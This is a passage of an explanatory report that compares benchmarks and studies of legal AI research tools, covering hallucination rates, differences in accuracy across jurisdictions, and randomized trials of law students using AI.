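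Vals AI left legal research out of its first report and covered it in a second, *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Large American law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers. Vals later dropped one question because it contained a mistake. In the first three weeks of July 2025, Vals gave the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT Team, which searched the web. Lawyers from one American firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any tools they liked except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

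The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, as did ChatGPT, and LawNext reports 71% for the lawyers. The specialist products scored higher than ChatGPT on sources, at 76% to 70%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question on average, while the AI products took seconds or minutes.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI attributes this to questions that required understanding context, comparing several jurisdictions, or using judgment to combine sources. One question was whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim treble damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognized that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some mistook it for a question about real estate.

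Elsewhere the lawyers lost marks for being brief. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofits, they cited the statute and one case but barely explained the exceptions. They scored 18%, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%. But the lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products across the whole test. Vals suggests that the lawyers often had the right answer but left out points in the reference answer.

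Only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction. Average scores on these were 14 points lower, though ChatGPT's score did not fall. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The answer was three, including Colorado, whose law had just changed, and none of the specialist products found all three.

The accuracy score is easy to misread because it averages minor and serious errors together. Graders gave each answer 0 to 3 points, and an answer with minor factual errors or omissions could still earn 2 if its conclusion was right. A tool would score 80% if 40% of its answers earned 3 points and 60% earned 2, although most of its answers had something wrong or missing. Another tool would also score 80% if four in five of its answers were perfect and the rest earned 0. A lawyer would have to use these two tools very differently.

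Each question named the law to search, for example "Search California primary law", which also helped the AI products by making them less likely to use law from the wrong jurisdiction. But Vals held the products back by allowing no follow-up questions and not using their special workflows. Artificial Lawyer points out in *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* that the lawyers do not seem to have had strong incentives or a supervising partner to send weak answers back. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told the site that the study had not covered research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

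The biggest gap is that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the scores do not cover the products that most American lawyers use. vLex entered its Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, and told LawNext that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before the results appear, and a company with a poor result has good reason to do so, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals also has a customer relationship with at least one of the four vendors that stayed.

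### How small error rates add up

Outsiders can't swap one component of a commercial product for another to see what changes. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, published in August 2026, Souvick Das and two colleagues at the University of Luxembourg analyzed the answers of eight researcher-built systems to 317 questions. There were 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

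Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 or E5, with one of four language models. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares embeddings. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. None of the four was among the leading models when the study appeared.

The study broke each answer into individual factual claims and recorded which the evidence supported. The table gives the broader of its two measures, which counts a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts or does not support it.

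| System | Claims per answer, GDPR | Hallucinated claims, GDPR | Answers with at least one, GDPR | Answers with at least one, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 41.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
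| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 32.1% |

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 was wrong in only 1.5% of its claims but in a fifth of its answers. The two figures are consistent. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An error rate of 1.5% over 17.9 claims predicts 23.7%, a little above the observed 20.1%. For the same system on the civil code, an error rate of 1.2% over 7.5 claims predicts 8.7%, compared with the observed 8.3%.

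The formula slightly overestimates the share of faulty answers because errors cluster. Half of this system's 30 faulty GDPR answers contained two or more hallucinated claims. The answers also varied a lot in length, which lowers the expected share a little further. The formula is still close enough for a rough estimate. At an error rate of 1.5% per claim, a research memo with 40 claims would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

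A system can therefore look better by writing less. GPT-4 with E5 made wrong claims twice as often as GPT-5 with BM25, but had the same share of faulty GDPR answers because its answers were less than half as long. Someone who needs one fact might prefer the shorter answers, but someone preparing a memo would get more correct information per error from GPT-5.

The search method also affected reliability, but not in the same direction for every model. On the civil code, switching from BM25 to E5 cut Mixtral's share of faulty answers from 41.1% to 13.7% but raised GPT-5's from 8.3% to 22.0%. A buyer therefore can't learn much about a product's reliability from its language model alone.

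The stricter measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. It lowers the share of faulty GDPR answers from GPT-5 with E5 from 36.2% to 5.3%, so most of its hallucinations were unsupported additions that might still be true. However, the strict figures may be unreliable. Contradicted claims are supposed to be a subset of the hallucinated ones, so the strict rate should never exceed the loose one, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the loose rate. The paper also leaves expert review of the labels to future work.

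The main set had only 13 false-premise questions, too few to support firm conclusions. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the 13, while Mixtral with BM25 hallucinated on all five about the civil code. A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, many with false premises, for six of the systems. On the new GDPR questions, all six hallucinated more often when the premise was false than on general questions. The rates on false premises ranged from 11.5% for GPT-4 with E5 to 53.9% for Llama with BM25. On the civil code, two of the six did slightly better with false premises.

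The new questions also changed which system did best. GPT-5 with BM25 had done best on the civil code at first, but its share of faulty answers rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 now did best on both laws, with 4.2% faulty answers on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. The GPT systems still did better overall than those using Llama, as Das and colleagues stress. But someone who had used the first test to choose a system for the civil code would have got far more faulty answers on the second, even though the law and the software were the same.

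### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, so the same answer could get a different mark in each. Magesh and colleagues reject an answer for a single false statement, Vals AI gives such an answer partial credit, and the looser Luxembourg measure also penalizes claims that may be true but lack support.

Answer length explains some of the gap between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI, as Magesh and colleagues noted, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%, which is roughly halfway to Westlaw's 33%. The other half of the gap must have another cause, such as the reasoning errors that were common in Westlaw's answers. This estimate assumes that both tools made the same number of claims per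 word, which nobody has checked.

The questions also differed in difficulty. Magesh and colleagues sought out disputed and recently changed law, whereas Vals AI asked law firms for everyday questions from private practice and specified the jurisdiction in each. Thomson Reuters based its 90% figure on its customers' questions. All three results could be right for the questions used. A lawyer who mostly looks up settled rules can expect results closer to those Vals AI found than a lawyer who works on appeals, where the law is often unsettled.

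The measured benefit of retrieval depends on what the specialist tools are compared with. In 2024, they hallucinated less than a version of GPT-4 that could not search. When compared with a ChatGPT that could search the web in 2025, they were no more accurate but scored six points higher on sources. This is some evidence that a legal database still helps, at least for finding authorities that a lawyer can cite. The 2025 comparison did not include Westlaw or Lexis, the two largest databases, so it provides no evidence about them.

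### Vendors' tests and the current products

Newer products have since replaced those that Magesh and colleagues tested. Thomson Reuters has sold CoCounsel Legal since August 2025 and released its next generation in the United States on 20 August 2026. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the new version uses software from Anthropic to plan and carry out work in several steps, and can check whether a cited source supports a statement. That would address the misgrounded answers of 2024 if it works well, but the announcement gives no error rate.

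Thomson Reuters has its own benchmark, CoCoBench. Tyler Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, describes the benchmark in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026). Lawyers write each task, supply realistic documents and draft a model answer. The evaluation also covers the sources the system used along the way, since an early mistake can carry through to a polished final memo. In one task, the system gets only an antitrust complaint against a client and must research the law and write the client a memo on its defenses.

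*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports results released on 13 August 2026. Experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated average of six hours each. The system finished each task in under eight minutes. On nearly 40% of the tasks, the reviewers preferred its work to the model answer written by an expert.

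That is impressive if the reviewers were impartial, and tasks of this length are closer to legal practice than single questions are. But on the other 60% or so, the system's work was no better than the expert's. Alexander does not say how often it was much worse or contained a serious mistake, which a lawyer needs to know when deciding how carefully to check a memo. The post also gives no competitor's score, although it says that differences between products become clearer on realistic work, and it doesn't say whether the reviewers knew which answer came from the company's product.

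Alexander agrees with the Stanford researchers that a misgrounded citation can be more dangerous than an invented case. CoCoBench records the two errors separately. Publishing those counts, along with a sample of the tasks, would let outsiders compare CoCounsel Legal with the 2024 Westlaw tool.

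## How accuracy varies between jurisdictions

The best-known studies of legal hallucination tested American law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 41 legal benchmarks, which found only six from Latin America, all Brazilian. A lawyer in Bogotá therefore has to guess how well a model will do on Colombian law from its scores on foreign law.

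It is risky to infer a model's accuracy in one jurisdiction from its score in another. In a test from late 2024, three leading models misstated the law in 45% of replies about Los Angeles and 61% of replies about Sydney, although the problems were the same. A score from elsewhere can still help distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared their Thai results with a general index of model ability and found that the index separated good models from poor ones but did not rank the best ones correctly.

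### The same problems in three cities

Comparing a model's knowledge of two legal systems is hard because their laws differ in length, subject and structure. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) uses functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts from a practical problem and compares how each system solves it.

The researchers took 100 posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They cut each post to a sentence or two of facts and one question, and removed words that gave away the country, such as "DMV". They then wrote three versions of each problem, set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In one problem, a landlord still has the tenant's deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

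GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer each question, then cite and summarize the exact provision that supported the answer. The researchers asked every question ten times and kept the most common reply, which gave 900 replies in all. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the cited provisions.

A summary that was right in most essential respects counted as a minor hallucination. For example, one reply gave California's deposit rule correctly but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). Anything worse was a major hallucination. A reply about a defendant who flees before a trial in Sydney cited a section as giving the court power to issue an arrest warrant, but that section is about challenging the loss of parole. The two lawyers' agreement on the replies they both marked was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

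| Share of replies with a hallucination | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| All subjects | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All subjects, major only | 24% | 37% | 46% |

Only 0.5% of the replies named a law that does not exist. Nearly all the errors were wrong section numbers or wrong summaries of real laws. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of major hallucinations in Los Angeles (13%) but the highest in London (40%), so choosing it for its Los Angeles score would not have helped a user in London.

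Curran and colleagues did not test why accuracy varies, but they suspect the training data is the cause, because a large jurisdiction probably has more web pages about its laws. California has 39 million people and New South Wales, Sydney's state, has 8 million. A comparison within Sydney supports this explanation. The Fair Work Act, which covers employment, applies throughout Australia, and 39% of the replies that cited it contained a hallucination. The Residential Tenancies Act applies only in New South Wales, and all 32 replies that cited it were wrong.

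The employment row of the table fits this explanation, since the models did as well on Sydney as on Los Angeles in the subject where Australian law is mostly national. But population cannot explain all of the variation, because the models did worse on London than on California even though London's law is mostly that of England and Wales, which have about 60 million people. The way a place organizes its law may also matter. The replies cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes contain most of the relevant rules, and 78 for London.

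Sydney's overall rate also depends heavily on one Act. Without the 32 replies on the Residential Tenancies Act, it would be about 56%, close to London's. The study also counts replies saying that no written law applied as free of hallucination. Gemini gave this reply about a quarter of the time, and leaving those replies out raises its Sydney hallucination rate from 63% to 83%.

### When a model assumes the wrong country

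Curran and colleagues always named the city, but people who ask a chatbot about overtime or taxes may not think to. The model may then apply the law of the wrong place, which is one way jurisdictional slippage begins. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested whether the language of a question affects which country a model assumes.

One study tested seven AI models on 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Mandarin Chinese. Four models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt three times, once with no further instructions, once with an instruction to be helpful, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A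 bilingual annotator recorded which country each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

When the models had no further instructions, 51% of their answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese law, and 24% of their answers to English prompts assumed American law. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the models had to give a single answer, 53.3% of the answers in Chinese assumed Chinese law, and 74.5% of those in English assumed American law.

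All seven models shifted in the same direction, wherever their developers were based. The American models assumed American law in under 1% of their answers to Chinese prompts. A Chinese speaker who works in Toronto could therefore ask about overtime in Chinese and get Chinese labor law, then ask in English and get American law.

Wang and Suresh suggest that English web pages about topics such as income tax mostly mention American institutions, and that the people who rate answers during training may reinforce this. Providers may also add hidden instructions about location. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its prompts were also vaguer than most real questions, and the annotators did not check whether each answer was correct for the country it assumed.

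Naming the jurisdiction prevents this mistake, but a model told about several jurisdictions can still confuse them. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in which the same facts lead to different results in China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. The models had to answer for one jurisdiction at a time, then pick the correct combination of three results from a list, and finally match each jurisdiction to its result.

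| Model | One country | Right combination | Matching all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |

The near-perfect scores are partly due to the study's design. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models agreed on its answer and sources, which removed many of the hard ones. The low scores for matching may also overstate how much the models confuse countries. GPT-5.6 and Gemini seem to have got all three countries wrong on more than 40% of the questions. A model that only swaps two countries still gets the third right, so something else, perhaps the answer format, probably explains many of these failures.

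### Japan and Colombia

Accuracy also varies within one legal system with the kind of source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) tested o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2024 and early 2025, on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered first with the question alone, then with sample answers from earlier exams, and then with both the sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. Experts from a Japanese law faculty scored the 189 answers, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent they mentioned.

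Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents. As with the Thai sections, numbering probably explains part of this gap, because a made-up article number often matches a real article. The rates also reflect o3 more than the other two models, because o3 produced 80% of the false mentions.

| False mentions of laws and precedents | Question only | With examples | With examples and statutes |
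|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Adding the statutes reduced false mentions for all three models. It raised the average essay score only slightly for o3, from 29.4 to 30.5 out of 100, and more for Claude, from 30.4 to 37.1. GPT-4o had by far the lowest scores, and its low rate of false mentions is less impressive because it cited only five to eight sources per answer, while o3 cited 26 or more. One of the researchers had selected the right statutes in advance, so an ordinary search tool would probably help less.

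The Colombian results, from October 2026, show how much the form of the question matters. Manrique and colleagues put 1,042 questions to 15 models without web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. That score comes from an automated comparison with a reference answer and is not the share of answers that were right, but human experts ranked the models in much the same order. Only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct.

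Models that did well on the multiple-choice questions also did well on the written ones, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Multiple-choice scores could therefore help users choose a good model for Colombia while badly overstating how reliable it is. The study does not show that Colombian law is harder for models than American law, because the models did not take an equivalent American test. Neither Japan nor Colombia has a mixed legal system like those of Scotland and South Africa, which combine civil-law and common-law rules.

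### State and city law in the United States

American states write many of their own rules on unemployment insurance, and lawyers at the Department of Labor take more than six months to compile them into tables. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used the tables as the answer key for 1,647 yes/no questions, such as whether Alabama can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits.

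On a set of yes-or-no questions, Westlaw's tool for comparing states got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers who ran the test had helped to develop, got 83%.

Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often. It wrongly listed 20 states as having the power to deduct food-stamp debts, in some cases because it found a rule about child support. It also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem, finding only 29% of the rules it should have. On a sample of 24 questions, its accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

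The answer key also had mistakes. Of the 181 rules that STARA appeared to have invented, 135 were real rules that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the other two scores. The score for Westlaw's tool would probably have risen only slightly, since just 5 of the 47 apparent errors they checked were correct answers. The lawyers had missed nine rules in Michigan and apparently none in Arizona or Kentucky, so the accuracy of human experts also varied by state.

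In *Readme*, a commentary from the law firm Dentons Canada, Hurlburt (2025) notes that the lawyers in the Vals AI study also did much better than the AI products at comparing laws across the fifty states. Hurlburt doubts that the American results apply equally to Canada.

There is even less evidence on how accurately AI handles city and county rules on zoning, noise or housing. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected the codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, but did not test how well chatbots know them. They point out that none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a widely used American benchmark, involves a local ordinance.

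### Recently amended law

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on German statutes that had changed after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. Such objections needed a handwritten signature before 1 January 2025, but an email is now enough.

The database in this experiment held every version of six statutes, with the dates each version was in force. The system took the date from the question, discarded all versions not in force on that date, and searched the rest. The table gives the share of 115 questions on which the model reached the right outcome.

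| Model | From memory | With web search | With the dated database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 63% | 83% to 87%, depending on the search method |

Many of the questions had a yes/no answer, so guessing would have got about half of those right. Neither model gave fully correct reasoning when answering from memory, but with the database, the reasoning was fully correct in about half of the answers. The memory scores look somewhat worse than they otherwise would because the instructions told the models to rely only on supplied texts, and Claude declined to answer 22 times.

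AI can also make the opposite mistake and apply today's law to old facts. On single-provision questions about past events, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and about 80% with the database. Web search worked much worse for events before late 2014 than for later ones, probably because search engines tend to return current versions of the law. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues tried the database without the date filter on some of the questions.

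### Separating the causes

Recent change in the law is the best-supported cause, because researchers can swap one version of a statute for another and keep everything else the same. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this with Thai cases, scores fell by 0.79 points out of 10 where the legislature had since repealed the section. They also found that 67% of the Thai Supreme Court decisions they checked cite law that has since changed. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a Korean benchmark, cites earlier work which found that models often fail to adjust when statutes are revised.

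A shortage of training text is a plausible cause, but outsiders cannot check this because they cannot see the leading models' training data. The best evidence is still the contrast between national and state law in Sydney, which is only a correlation.

Closed sources lead to the same errors as scarce ones, but the remedy is open access rather than more writing about the law. American local law is plentiful (Peskoff and colleagues processed about 7 million pages of it), but the codes are scattered across commercial websites, and no central list shows where each one is. Some of these websites block automated downloads or force long pauses between them.

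The effect of language is harder to isolate. *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026) reports that models split Ukrainian legal text into 1.6 times as many pieces as English, which raises costs and makes examples in a prompt less effective. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), from Taiwan, argues that tests built on common law emphasize comparing precedents, so good results may not carry over to countries that rely on codes. But language cannot explain the gap between Los Angeles and Sydney, where both use English. A cleaner test would use a country such as Canada, which enacts each statute in two official languages, so that only the language would differ.

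Similar rules in other jurisdictions can make a model more or less accurate. Luxembourg's civil code has French roots, which may be one reason GPT-5 at first did no worse on it than on the GDPR. But a model can also give the rule of a better-known neighboring jurisdiction by mistake. Wang and Suresh mention a magazine report of Canadian accountants correcting AI advice that had applied American tax rules. This error seems to be rare when the system searches one state's code at a time. STARA, which worked this way, cited the wrong state in only two of its wrong answers.

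### Whether better models and databases close the gap

Much of this evidence comes from older models or from models that answered from memory, so accuracy may now vary less between jurisdictions. In CrossLex, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 95% of the single-country questions correctly for China but only 57% for Germany, while the four large commercial models scored at least 93% for every country.

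Legal databases help weaker models most. In the Thai test, a tool that searched the law in force raised the best open-weight score from 3.92 to 6.39 out of 10 and the best overall score from 7.40 to 7.78, narrowing the gap from about 3.5 points to 1.4. On the amended German statutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the database did far better than the newer GPT-5.1 with web search.

But having the right text does not ensure a correct answer. Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools search large collections of state law and still did badly on unemployment insurance. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right outcome on only 44% to 50% of the single-provision questions about past German law, even with the dated database. Retrieval also brought only limited gains in CrossLex when the score included citations.

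The models in the Colombian test got about half of their citations wrong, while the best models in the Thai test invented almost none. These results are closer than they look, because the Colombian figure includes real legal norms that did not fit the question, and the models in the Thai test also often cited different sections from those the court cited.

A database also has to be kept current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes an experiment in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. It also reports that models asked to incorporate an amendment into a statute produced an exact match only 50% of the time, and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments. A country that doesn't publish up-to-date consolidated statutes therefore can't rely on a model to write them. Even Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and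 colleagues had to use a privately run website.

The most direct test would be to repeat *Place Matters* with late-2026 models, first answering from memory and then with each city's statutes supplied. The Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales would be a good statute to start with.

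## Experiments with lawyers, students and lay people who use AI

A person who works with an AI tool can correct its mistakes, overlook them or add new ones, so the tool's own score only partly reflects the quality of the work a client or court receives. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI should be judged by whether lawyers who use it outperform similar lawyers who don't. Schwarcz has worked on three randomized trials that made this comparison with law students. AI saved time in all three, and the two later trials also found clear gains in quality. The evidence on practising lawyers and on people without a lawyer is much more limited.

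### Faster work, then better work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first trial, held in the summer of 2023. Sixty Minnesota students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, using GPT-4 for some tasks but not others. GPT-4 cut the time taken by 12% (the memo) to 32% (the contract). Grades rose by at most 0.24 points on a four-point scale, and fell slightly on the memo. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, weaker students gained more than strong ones.

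In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer kinds of tool with second- and third-year students at Minnesota and Michigan in October and early November 2024. Vincent AI, from the legal database company vLex, ran on GPT-4o and searched legal sources before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, worked through problems at length before answering but had no legal database.

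The six tasks resembled a junior lawyer's work and included a client email, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, a nondisclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint. According to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), a computer randomly assigned the students to three groups. Each group did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI, rotated so that every task was done under all three conditions. Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the quality score was the average of these five grades. The students reported their own times.

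The table gives the results from the March 2025 working paper, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025).

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four tasks that improved | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | |
| Hallucinations in the submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

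The gains came mostly in litigation tasks, and neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement. Both tools made the writing clearer and better organized, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyze a single document, the complaint. A supervising lawyer who takes polished writing as a sign of careful research could therefore easily trust AI-assisted work too much.

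vLex's announcement says that Vincent "hallucinates even less than human researchers", but that rests on three errors against four. Each condition produced about 250 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare in all of them. Even the gap between o1-preview's 11 and the 4 without AI could be luck. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 12% of the time.

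The time savings are a safer guide to what a law firm could expect than the productivity gains. The working-paper abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of up to 115% with Vincent AI and 140% with o1-preview, and the journal version gives a range of 50% to 130%. The registered measure of productivity is the quality score divided by the minutes spent. But combining Vincent's largest gain in quality with its largest saving in time gives only 83% (1.15 ÷ 0.63 = 1.83), and the same calculation for o1-preview gives 78%. The reported gains are probably higher because the researchers calculated productivity for each student and then averaged the results. A student who writes a decent letter in 15 minutes counts as four times as productive as one who writes an equally good letter in an hour, so a few very fast students can pull the average up.

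Accounts also differ on how many students took part. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, and LawNext both give 127 for the working paper. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the journal version, whose abstract has no count. Clio sells Vincent but has no obvious reason to get this number wrong, and the changed productivity range suggests that the researchers revised their analysis before publication. They registered the trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration does not prove that they chose their measures before seeing the data. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the research.

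### Working without the AI afterwards

A common worry is that lawyers who let AI digest the sources will understand them less well. Schwarcz tested this in the fall of 2025 with Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, and they released the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year Minnesota students worked on an obscure question, when a restriction on a piece of personal property binds its later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

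1. **Synthesis, 75 minutes.** The students read five sources and wrote a memo that set out the legal rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
2. **Comprehension, 10 minutes.** They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. **Application, 60 minutes.** They wrote a second memo, applying the rule to new facts. Nobody had AI, but the students could consult their first memo.
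4. **Revision, 20 minutes.** Everyone used Gemini to improve the second memo.

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* found that synthesis memos written with AI were 50% to 70% better and took less time. The AI group then wrote better application memos than the other group without the tool, although the researchers had predicted that it would struggle. Its multiple-choice answers showed no loss of understanding.

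In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview from May 2026, Schwarcz says that this advantage disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the rule, and that the understanding carried over. But the students could consult their first memos while writing the second. A better first memo could therefore have helped them write a better second one even if they understood the law no better, and the advantage would still disappear under the same control. The multiple-choice test is better evidence about understanding because it allowed no notes, but it had only six questions, and the researchers report only that AI did no harm there.

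The students also used Gemini more carefully than many people would. The researchers had told them to check its summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear.

In the revision task, weak memos tended to improve with Gemini's help, but strong ones often got slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left deferred to the AI and did not notice when it made a precise sentence vaguer, but calls this speculation.

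Another possible cause is regression to the mean. A memo's grade depends partly on luck, such as getting a generous grader, and a memo with a very high first grade probably benefited from good luck. Its next grade will tend to be lower even if nobody changes a word, just as a very low grade will tend to rise. Every student used AI for the revision, so without a group that revised by hand, it is unclear how much of the pattern came from AI. Until someone runs that comparison, a lawyer with a good draft has reason to check each AI edit before accepting it.

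### From students to practice

Random assignment is the main strength of these trials. Lawyers who choose to use AI may differ from those who avoid it in skill, workload or type of practice, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The trials assigned the tool at random, so a difference between groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of the tool. Advanced students are also a fair stand-in for new lawyers, and Schwarcz notes that firms give students real work over the summer.

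How AI would affect experienced lawyers' work is less clear. Schwarcz expects them to gain more from it because they are better at judging whether work is sound. He has not tested this because he would need about 100 lawyers for three hours each and cannot afford to pay them. Lawyers also choose when to use AI, whereas participants in the trials were assigned to use it. The benefits could therefore be larger in practice, since the students in 2023 correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped them most.

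As with the Vals AI accuracy scores, an average can hide a serious error. On the scale from the 2024 trial, a memo that scored 1 for accuracy because it cited an invented case would still average 5 if it scored 6 on every other criterion, but a judge might impose a sanction for that mistake. An error that occurs once in a thousand documents would probably not appear among 250.

No trial has lasted longer than a few weeks, so none can show whether years of using AI would weaken a lawyer's skills or prevent a beginner from acquiring them. Schwarcz considers this the biggest risk and still bans AI for his first-year students.

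### Whether lawyers notice the errors

Lawyers have to check what they file, so the reliability of AI-assisted legal work depends heavily on how many errors they catch. Researchers could test this directly by planting mistakes in AI-written memos, giving the memos to practising lawyers and counting the mistakes they miss. We have found no such experiment. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found only a small literature on legal AI. Apart from tests of the tools themselves, it covers a comparison in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors.

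The 2024 trial partly shows how well students catch AI hallucinations. The work they did with o1-preview still contained 11 when they handed it in, but nobody knows how many others they had caught first.

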